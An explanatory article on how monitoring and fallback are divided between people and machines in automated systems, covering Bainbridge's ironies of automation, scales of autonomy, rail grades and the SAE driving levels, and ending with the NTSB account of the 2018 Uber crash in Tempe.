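# Who handles the unexpected in automated systems: monitoring and fallback as dimensions of autonomy

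## Three jobs in an automated system: doing, watching and taking over

An automated system is a machine or computer program that does a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, driverless trains and programs that fill in web forms. Few of these systems run entirely without people. Someone usually watches the machine or stands by to step in, and engineers describe how autonomous a system is largely by how much of that work remains with people. They usually use a scale of autonomy, also called a set of levels of automation, which runs from full human control to full machine control. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, first for underwater vehicles and later for aircraft, trains and cars.

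A single scale of autonomy can hide the fact that there are three jobs to assign. Execution is carrying out the task from moment to moment, such as steering and braking. Monitoring is watching the surroundings, or the system's own behaviour, for anything that needs a response. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person takes over the task or the machine brings itself to a safe state.

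Heating oil to fry chips involves all three jobs. With a pan on an ordinary hob, the cook adjusts the heat, watches for smoke, and switches the hob off if smoke appears. A smoke alarm automates part of the monitoring and nothing else. An electric fryer with a thermostat controls the temperature itself, but if the thermostat sticks, the cook still has to notice the smoke and pull the plug. A fryer that also has a thermal cut-out, a switch that breaks the circuit when the oil gets too hot, handles both monitoring and fallback for that fault. Some hobs have a cut-out but no thermostat, so the cook controls the heat and a sensor under the pan shuts off the power at a dangerous temperature.

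A person can execute a task while a machine watches and steps in, or the other way round, so a designer who gives one job to the machine must still decide who gets the other two. The jobs are less independent for the person, because doing a task helps them keep track of its current state. A cook who has not touched the heat for twenty minutes knows less about the state of the oil than one who has been adjusting it all along.

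People who share a task with automation mostly have one of two roles. A supervisor must watch the system continuously and correct it without being prompted. A fallback-ready user may look away, but must respond to a takeover request (the system's alert that a person must take control) or to a fault obvious enough to need no alert. The cook standing over the thermostat fryer is a supervisor. A cook in the next room who relies on the smoke alarm for safety is a fallback-ready user, and is at risk if the alarm fails.

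### Four kinds of unexpected situation

How hard the fallback is depends on what has gone wrong and on how much the responder has to go on.

The easiest case is a fault that the system detects and signals, such as a sensor failure that sets off an alarm. Whoever must respond has to be within reach, understand the alarm and have enough time to act on it. In a large plant, even this can go badly. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that industrial control room operators with many control loops to look after need alarms to get to the right part of the plant quickly, but that a wall of red lights all flashing at once does not help them.

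A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect, so it gives no warning. The responder has to notice it unprompted, which means watching all the time and knowing what correct behaviour looks like. Automation can make this harder by "camouflaging" the fault, as Bainbridge puts it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level and the tank springs a leak. The controller opens the inlet valve further and further to compensate, and the displayed level stays normal until the valve can open no more. By then the leak may be beyond control. Someone working the valve by hand could have noticed much earlier that the tank was taking more water than usual. Bainbridge recommends that automation monitor variables for unusual movements as well as correct them, and that automatic systems fail obviously. Until they do, silent failures need a supervisor to catch them, because nothing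 will alert a fallback-ready user.

A system can be in perfect working order and still leave its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places) for which it was designed. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, a proposal for adjusting a car's automation to the driver and the surroundings, give the example of features that a driver can activate only on highways and in clear weather. The system can give minutes of notice before the highway ends, because the end is on the map, but heavy rain may leave much less time. In both cases, the system or the driver has to know the limits of the domain and compare them with present conditions. If the system does this, it can ask a person to take over, or it can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. Halin and colleagues write that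 more highly automated vehicles bring themselves to this state at the edge of their domain. If the system cannot recognise the edge, the driver has to, and Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, doubt that drivers can. They argue that a driver is unlikely to know when to switch the automation off, because so many of the tasks are hidden and depend on one another.

When an event occurs that nobody designed for, neither the software nor the manual covers it, so the responder needs to understand the system well enough to improvise. Training helps only indirectly because, as Bainbridge notes, an instructor cannot simulate an unknown fault. Operators can instead practise general strategies for working through a problem with the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover unknown faults either, and employers count on the operator to handle them. Bainbridge finds it ironic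 to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system for their intelligence.

These situations overlap. An event nobody designed for often triggers no alarm, because nobody wrote a detector for it. To a driver, an unannounced exit from the design domain looks much like any other silent failure. Alarms can also fail silently. In practice, the situations differ in who or what detects the problem first, and in how much that person or machine then has to work out.

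### How scales of autonomy came to separate the jobs

The idea of ranking levels of automation came out of work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance with help from a computer. They ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between the person and the computer. At the lowest level the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer lists the options and then suggests one, which the person can ignore. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upward it acts on its own. It always reports afterwards at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for a report at level 9. At level 10 it also determines whether to do the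 job at all.

This scale describes who decides and who acts. It covers monitoring only indirectly, through the veto at level 6 and the reports at higher levels. It doesn't cover fallback, since a level 7 system has the same place on the scale whether it has just done the right thing or the wrong thing. It would be unfair to blame the scale for this. Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan said, forty years later, that he never intended the levels to be "a prescription for designing automation".

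Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, later divided the task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. A designer can give each function to the person, to the computer or to both. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, people benefited most from having the computer implement the choices. After a failure, however, performance recovered less well when the design had taken people out of implementation. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to come next),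 but improved performance only slightly.

Endsley and Kaber list monitoring, but only in the narrow sense of reading displays to do the task, not watching the automation. They do not list fallback, but they test it by taking the automation away from people during the experiment.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a similar division a year later, into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a design can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. A weather radar that gathers and processes signals but leaves the pilot to choose the route is high on the first two stages and low on the others. Under this scheme, a designer considers recovery from failure when choosing a level, and avoids levels that leave operators complacent or out of practice, but the scale itself does not include recovery.

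International standards define four Grades of Automation for trains. As the grade rises, the system takes on more functions and relies less on operating staff, according to *Goal-setting Principles*, guidance on unattended trains from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* sets out the duties. At grade 1, the driver does all the driving and handles emergencies, while a protection system monitors the driving and steps in only if the driver exceeds safe limits. At grade 2, which London's Victoria line uses, the system controls speed and braking and stops the train precisely. The driver starts the train, operates the doors, supervises and manages emergencies. At grade 3, an attendant is on board but does no driving. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, defines a grade 4 train as one that runs without any staff on board.

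The industry's usual summary table for these grades has a column for operation during disruption, which lists the driver at grades 1 and 2, the attendant at grade 3 and the system at grade 4. The grade 4 entry needs some care, because the railway still has staff elsewhere even when nobody is aboard the train. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, also looks beyond the grade. In draft guidance, it told railways that their risk assessments should consider how, and how far, a driver or an attendant fulfils the basic functions of train operation. The SAE levels for road vehicles, from the engineering body SAE International, also have a separate column for fallback.

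| Scale | What it divides | Who responds when things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | One decision, from listing options to acting | No entry |
| Endsley and Kaber | Four functions of a control task | No entry; tested by experiment |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Four stages, from information to action | No entry; a criterion for choosing the level |
| Rail Grades of Automation | Starting, stopping, doors, disruption | Driver (grades 1 and 2), attendant (3), system (4) |
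| SAE levels | Execution, monitoring, fallback | An entry for every level that automates driving |

The person named in the last column may not be able to do the job. Canellas and Haga, who researched aviation and military operations before cars, compare the situation to working in a team of two. Only your teammate has seen the instructions. You know only that your teammate may at some point be unable to continue, that you will then have to finish the work immediately and without warning, and that any failure will be entirely your fault. Most people would want to watch that teammate constantly or do the whole job themselves.

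### Why the leftover jobs are the hard ones

The classic account of this predicament is by Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. Her paper deals with process industries and takes some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She adds that designers automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks to which the designer may have given little thought. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation".

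The tasks left to the operator are mostly monitoring and fallback. The operator has to check that the automation is working and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of how the plant behaves. Operators learn this by running the plant and seeing the results, and they can recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators in the control room, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

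An operator's knowledge of what the plant is doing goes out of date even faster. Someone in active control works from a running set of predictions and decisions that takes time to build up. In manual plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over from automation at a moment's notice lacks this preparation and must act on minimal information. Something is also usually wrong with the process when a takeover is needed. Bainbridge argues that this operator ought to have more skill than average and a lighter load.

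Monitoring is harder than it looks. People can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour, so designers add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in. If a computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. And if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the person should overrule it when they disagree. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. She concludes more generally that automating a process, paradoxically, leaves the operator with work that only somebody already in control of it could do.

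It is also an unpleasant job. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators working at night would go back to manual control unless a manager was there. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), from a survey of research needs, describes a growing number of jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do".

Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's findings rather than an experiment of her own, and some of those findings count against it. In a study by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them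 to think. So automation can leave people better prepared, at least when they would otherwise have too much to do.

Endsley and Kaber's result on recovery after failures fits Bainbridge's account well, though it comes from thirty people and a simulated task. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, say that human factors models have been of little use for predicting performance there, though they were still preparing the supporting paper when they wrote this. Their criticism gives designers a reason not to infer the size of a takeover problem from a level on a scale, but the problem remains. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted three decades after her paper.

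She did not recommend going back to manual control. One of her suggestions is that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is out of the question. Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators so rarely have to step in.

The rest of her advice depends on how quickly a failure develops. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. If the process can run for several minutes without intervention, a person has time to work out what is happening and act. Somewhat faster failures require drilled responses, which give operators more time if they rehearse them often on a realistic simulator. If the response takes more separate actions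 than a person can complete in time, the machine should perform some of them. When a failure runs its course within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. If nobody can provide such a response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the plant.

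## The SAE levels of driving automation

Public discussion of automated cars mostly uses six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which SAE International first issued in January 2014 in its document J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), consists mostly of definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number.

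The core of the first edition was a table with a column for each of the three jobs and one for the situations in which the system can work. The table appears in SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary sheet for that edition.

| Level | Execution (steering and speed) | Monitoring of the driving environment | Fallback | Driving modes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human driver | Human driver | Human driver | Not applicable |
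| 1, driver assistance | Human driver and system | Human driver | Human driver | Some |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human driver | Human driver | Some |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human driver | Some |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Some |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | All |

A driving mode is a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam.

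The SAE levels transfer tasks from the driver to the system one at a time. By Level 2 the system controls steering and speed, at Level 3 it also monitors the driving environment, and at Level 4 it also handles the fallback. Level 5 keeps the same division of tasks as Level 4 but removes the restriction on where the system works. SAE International called the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a key distinction because from Level 3 upward the system performs the entire driving task.

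This fixed order leaves out some combinations. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road while a person drives and brakes if a crash is imminent, much like the hob with a cut-out but no thermostat. SAE International does not count it as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A car with only emergency braking is therefore at Level 0, as is a car with only conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, is Level 1.

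Strictly, a level belongs to a feature and not to a car. The same car might offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The job of the person in the driver's seat depends on which feature is switched on.

### The German and American scales

SAE International took most of its scheme from BASt, the German Federal Highway Research Institute. In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues asked how German traffic and liability law would apply as cars did more of the driving. The answer depends on which tasks the driver still has, so the group defined its degrees of automation by those tasks. Its table, dated September 2010, has five degrees: driver only, assisted, partial, high and full automation.

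With partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must monitor it constantly and be ready to take over at any time. With high automation, the driver does not have to monitor the system constantly, and it prompts the driver to take over with "sufficient lead time". However, the system cannot reach a minimal risk condition from every starting point. With full automation, it can, and does so if the driver ignores the prompt. The group illustrated these levels with three imaginary motorway systems, which it called the assistant, the chauffeur and the pilot.

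For both high and full automation, Gasser and colleagues also specified that the system recognises all of its own limits. If it did not, the driver could not safely stop monitoring.

SAE International added a sixth level for systems that can drive anywhere, and changed the names. The new names have caused some confusion, because BASt's "highly automated" corresponds to SAE Level 3, while SAE calls Level 4 "high" automation. BASt's "full" automation corresponds to SAE Level 4, since the motorway pilot works only on motorways.

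The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set out its own scale in 2013 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. At Level 3, limited self-driving, the driver had to be available for occasional control, with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". NHTSA gave Google's car as an example. At Level 4, full self-driving, the vehicle performed all safety-critical functions for an entire trip, and nobody on board had to be available for control. Level 4 was the highest level, so the scale had no separate level for a car that can drive everywhere. It also had no obvious place for BASt's motorway pilot, which performs its own fallback but only for part of a trip.

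In early 2016, NHTSA was still using its own 2013 scale, and its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) described fully autonomous vehicles as Level 4. The US Department of Transportation then used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, wrote that this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

### What the 2021 edition counts as driving

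SAE International has kept the names and numbers of its levels but has done a lot of work on the terms underneath. The most important is the dynamic driving task, which means all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts:

1. steering
2. accelerating and braking
3. detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response
4. carrying out that response
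5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures

Choosing a destination, a route or a departure time is not part of the task, even if software does it.

Parts 3 and 4 together are called "object and event detection and response", which replaced the monitoring column of the 2014 table. The new column covers both seeing a pedestrian and braking for her. It also makes the division at Level 2 less tidy than it looked in 2014. A Level 2 system does some detection itself, since it must find the lane markings to stay in its lane. But it cannot recognise or respond to every event, so the driver must complete this part of the task. Because the car does not report what it has failed to detect, the driver has to watch for everything.

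Fallback is a separate function from the driving task, and the ability to do one does not imply the ability to do the other. A failure in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle can trigger fallback if it stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving task. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving manually, whereas a system that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

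With these terms, five questions fix the level of a feature:

1. Does the system steer or control the speed?
2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also perform object and event detection and response?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Is it restricted to an operational design domain?

A system that controls neither steering nor speed on a sustained basis is at Level 0. One that controls only one of them is at Level 1, and one that controls both but leaves the driver to complete the detection and response is at Level 2. A system that does the whole driving task but not the fallback is at Level 3. If it also does the fallback, it is at Level 4 if its domain is restricted and at Level 5 if it is not.

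Only that last question concerns the operational design domain, although the domain strongly affects how hard the system is to build. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the conditions of use are independent of each other, and that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature therefore needs to include both its level and its domain.

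The limits of a domain are also somewhat flexible. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear briefly, the system continues by using its map and the vehicle in front. When they disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request. The system determines when a change in conditions means it has left the domain. A Level 3 or Level 4 system has to monitor and enforce its own limits in this way, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 the driver determines whether using the system is appropriate.

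### Monitoring and receptivity

SAE International distinguishes four kinds of monitoring by what is being watched. The table shows who does each one.

| What needs watching | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The vehicle may check the driver | The vehicle may check the fallback-ready user | Little need |
| The driving environment | Driver, with limited help from the system | System | System |
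| The vehicle's condition | Driver | Nobody continuously; the user must respond to evident failures | System |
| The automation's own performance | Driver | System | System |

Monitoring the user mainly serves to catch misuse, including the complacency that develops when a system usually works. SAE International considers it useful mostly at Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition whether or not the user is attentive.

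The entry for the vehicle's condition at Level 3 depends on the distinction between monitoring and receptivity. Receptivity is a person's ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. In SAE International's example, somebody who hears a fire alarm and reacts was receptive to it but need not have been monitoring it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, by contrast, has to monitor both the road and the system rather than wait for an alert.

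The fallback-ready user at Level 3 only has to be receptive. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, the user must feel this and take over, even without a request. If the glass falls out of a door mirror, SAE International does not expect the user to notice, because the failure is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving.

Some faults are less clear-cut than a burst tyre or a lost mirror. SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that makes the car pull to the left under braking. At Level 2, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system detects the deviation, corrects it and goes into a reduced mode until it can stop. SAE International gives no Level 3 version of this example. A person at Level 3 might put a slight pull down to the road surface and go on reading, and the system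 is not required to monitor the vehicle for such faults.

Receptivity also depends on an alarm sounding. SAE International requires a Level 3 system to detect when it has failed or is about to leave its operational design domain, and to issue a timely request to intervene. The user relies entirely on that request for protection against faults in the automation.

### A Level 3 system that stops itself

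A Level 3 car may stop by itself if nobody responds, so that ability alone does not make a car Level 4, though many people assume otherwise. SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, an introduction to the 2021 edition that includes an interview with committee chair Barbara Wendling, identifies clearer language on the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as the main revision.

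In that edition, SAE International allows a Level 3 feature to perform the fallback automatically in some circumstances. For example, the feature might pull onto the hard shoulder when there is a clear one, but depend on its user when there is no shoulder. It remains at Level 3 because it cannot be relied on to reach a minimal risk condition in every case within its domain. A Level 4 feature must be able to reach that condition whenever necessary. A feature that can do so in most foreseeable conditions is still Level 3, and SAE International rules out calling it "partial" Level 4 or giving it a number such as 3.5.

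Who performs the fallback determines whether the user may fall asleep. If the system needs a human on even one occasion in a thousand, and nobody can predict which, the human has to be ready every time. SAE International gives an example at Level 4: if a motorway feature alerts its user shortly before the motorway ends and the user sleeps through it, the system performs the fallback itself. SAE therefore does not call the alert a request to intervene. The 2014 table used the term more loosely, defining Level 4 as driving that continues "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately to a request to intervene". In the 2021 edition, only a Level 3 system issues such a request.

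After issuing a request to intervene, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds". If the user does nothing, the vehicle may have a failure mitigation strategy that brings it to a controlled stop in its path. In SAE International's example, the traffic clears, a traffic jam feature reaches the end of its domain, the user ignores the request, and the car stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. SAE International classes this as a function of the vehicle, not the automated driving system, so it does not count as fallback or affect the level.

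Level 4 vehicles may also have a failure mitigation strategy, for rare catastrophic failures that disable the automated driving system itself, such as the loss of both main and backup power. Some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising, but SAE International uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" only for systems that do not need supervision.

From outside the car, these stops may be hard to tell apart. A Level 4 system that stops in its motorway lane after a fault can have reached a minimal risk condition, while a Level 3 car that stops in the same lane because its user ignored a request to take over has only mitigated a failure. The designer of a Level 4 system makes the system responsible for stopping safely, whereas at Level 3 the user is responsible and the stop in the lane is a backup in case the user fails. People disagree about whether anyone should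 build cars that depend on a user in this way.

### Three events at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a car on a motorway meets one of three problems: a radar sensor fails and the system detects the fault; a crash scene ahead lies outside the system's design domain; or the software classifies a dark sheet of plywood in the lane as a patch of fresh tar. The first two are close to SAE International's examples, and the third is an application of its definitions.

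| Event | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced sensor fault | The feature warns the driver and may disengage; the driver takes over at once | The system issues a takeover request and drives on for several seconds; the user takes over | The system uses backup equipment and brings the car to a minimal risk condition |
| Crash scene outside the domain | The driver notices it and drives around it | The system issues a takeover request; the user drives around it | The system stops safely; a person may drive on from there |
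| Plywood misread as tar | The supervising driver must notice and respond | No request and no fallback | No fallback |

With the radar fault, the levels differ mainly in how soon a person has to take over. At Level 2, a driver who is supervising properly is already watching the road and can take over immediately. At Level 3, the person may have been looking at something else, so the system has to keep control of the car until they take over. In SAE International's example, it slows the car while it waits. At Level 4, no one has to take over, but the car must have enough backup equipment to finish the manoeuvre without its radar.

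The levels differ in who must recognise the crash scene. A Level 2 system may be unable to recognise it and does not need to, because that is the driver's job. A Level 3 system must recognise that it cannot handle the situation and give the user enough warning to take over. The user then drives around the wreckage, so no minimal risk condition is necessary. A Level 4 system must also recognise its limit, but it can respond by stopping. It may also ask a person elsewhere for advice, which SAE International calls remote assistance, and then continue. If a Level 3 or Level 4 system fails to recognise the scene, the case resembles that of the plywood.

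In the plywood case, every component works and the road is well within the domain. At Level 2, the driver should see the board and steer or brake. SAE International would call this part of supervising the feature rather than fallback, because a supervising driver responds to what the feature misses. It also would not call the misreading a system failure, because at Levels 1 and 2 it excludes transient lapses that come from inherent design limits and leave the system able to continue its part of the task.

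At Level 3, fallback begins with a system failure or an exit from the domain. The car has not left its domain. The misreading is arguably a failure, since the exclusion for transient lapses covers only Levels 1 and 2, but the system issues no takeover request because it has determined that the road is clear, not that it has failed. The user has no duty to watch the road, and a board lying on it is not an evident fault in the vehicle. The failure mitigation strategy does not apply either, because it requires an unanswered request or a disabled system. The car drives over the board at speed, and the user may have no warning before the impact.

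The same happens at Level 4. The extra capability of a Level 4 system does not protect the passengers here, because it improves the response only to problems that somebody or something has detected. From Level 3 upward, the system monitors its own performance. SAE International's notes include "undiagnosed driving automation system errors" among the events that object and event detection and response must cover, so at these levels the system is responsible for detecting its own undiagnosed errors.

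A person might still intervene by chance. A Level 3 user who happens to look up and see the board can take over, and the system must hand over control immediately. A Level 4 system may delay the handover for safety, and some Level 4 vehicles have no controls for a person to use. Such chance intervention is not part of anyone's role, so a designer cannot rely on it.

A second, independent detector could turn the silent failure into one the system can handle. If a laser scanner registers a raised edge where the camera has found only tar, the car can detect the disagreement and brake. J3016 allows manufacturers to fit such a detector but doesn't require it, because the document sets no performance requirements. It treats crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system from Level 3 upward, and notes that emergency braking is not a standalone feature on a vehicle built for driverless operation.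 Under this scheme, a Level 0 car may have an independent monitor, in its emergency braking system, that a Level 4 car lacks.

BASt's definitions require the system to recognise all of its limits, and in the plywood case it fails to do so. On a strict reading, a system that makes this mistake is not highly automated in BASt's sense. It remains at SAE Level 3 or Level 4, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and performing below that design does not automatically change it.

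### Criticisms of the levels

A common complaint about the levels is that the manufacturer assigns them and no outsider can verify them by testing. SAE International agrees that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, and says the level expresses "the design intention for the feature". Critics say this lets companies choose whichever level suits them. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that a company developing a self-driving car can avoid the rules for higher levels by calling its system Level 2.

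SAE International replies that J3016 is descriptive and imposes no requirements. On this view, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote user for fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but that does not make it "non-compliant" or "unsafe". This defence is reasonable for a document that only defines terms. It is less convincing when legislators attach duties to the levels, and SAE International lists helping to settle the scope of laws and regulations among the document's purposes.

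Critics also object that the roles are those the designer expects, not those people actually perform. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Somebody who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still the "fallback-ready user", although neither ready nor able to take over. SAE International has a good reason for this, since a feature's level would otherwise change every time somebody picked up a phone. But the fallback column then shows only who has been given the job, and whether that person can do it matters more for estimating how safe a car is.

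The rule also applies to prototypes. A feature that a company intends to be Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even during tests in which a person in the driver's seat must constantly supervise it and intervene, although Level 4 implies that nobody needs to do so.

The term "minimal risk condition" attracts criticism because a reader might take it to mean the safest state the vehicle could reach, which the definition does not require. SAE International accepts several quite different outcomes: a stop in the current lane, a stop away from moving traffic, or a return to the depot. A stop on a quiet campus road and a stop in the fast lane of a motorway at night can both qualify, though their risks are very different. SAE International answers that the right choice depends on the fault, the domain and the circumstances, and that a system may weigh the risks of continuing, pulling off the road or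 stopping in place. That is true, but it means that "reaches a minimal risk condition" is not in itself a safety claim, and that judging safety also requires knowing where the vehicle will stop and whether other traffic might hit it.

Finally, the six levels are numbered in order up to full automation, so readers will naturally take them for a ranking. SAE International says that the numbers are only labels and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, but the 2014 summary described a "step-wise progression through the levels".

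Koopman has proposed replacing the levels with four modes based on what the person must do. In assistive mode, the person drives and the car helps. In supervised mode, the car drives and the person must watch it continuously. In automated mode, the person need not watch the road but may have other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts. In autonomous mode, no person has any responsibility for safety on the journey. The fallback-ready user has no separate mode because Koopman does not want people to be held responsible for a car's driving after being told not to watch.

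Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a different set of categories in 2023. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, describe systems as eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off and hands-off, or having no driver. A buyer can understand these categories without reading SAE's 41-page document. They also split SAE's Level 2 into systems that require hands on the wheel and systems that do not. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the categories, since it sells products in several of them.

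Both schemes make the person's duties clearer than a number does. They do not solve the problem of the plywood, because when the user is allowed to look away, only the system is monitoring. But a label can make this clear, so that a regulator or a buyer knows to ask how well the system checks itself.

SAE International and ISO are revising the taxonomy, but no new edition seems to have appeared. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart to J3016, is still in its first edition, and ISO has marked it for revision. A project entry under the same title from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the work to August 2023. The planned document number includes "CD", for committee draft, an early stage of ISO's process.

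## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving prototype belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety operator, someone a developer pays to supervise an unfinished system on public roads and take over when it goes wrong.

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. The NTSB wrote that Uber intended the system to be Level 4, whereas *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, classifies the car as Level 3. In either case, Vasquez's role was to supervise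 the system, as a driver does at Level 2.

### Who held each job

Uber's software did all the driving on a route the company had mapped in advance, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. Vasquez was the only person monitoring the road and the software, and she was also the fallback. Uber's procedures required her to hold her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, which meant looking away from the road. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but she had to enforce the other limits of its operational design domain, such as not driving in heavy rain.

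Volvo had fitted the car, an XC90, with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched both off whenever its own software was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had given investigators another reason, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Volvo's systems stayed on as a backup when a person drove the car, but Vasquez was the only backup when Uber's software was driving.

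### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. The table combines the car's data with the video of Vasquez, both from the NTSB. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
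| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the class to vehicle, still stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the class to bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
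| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the class to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the class to bicycle, fully in the car's path; can no longer steer around it; starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
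| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Each time it changed Herzberg's class, it also discarded her previous positions. It therefore tracked her most of the way across the road without identifying that she was crossing.

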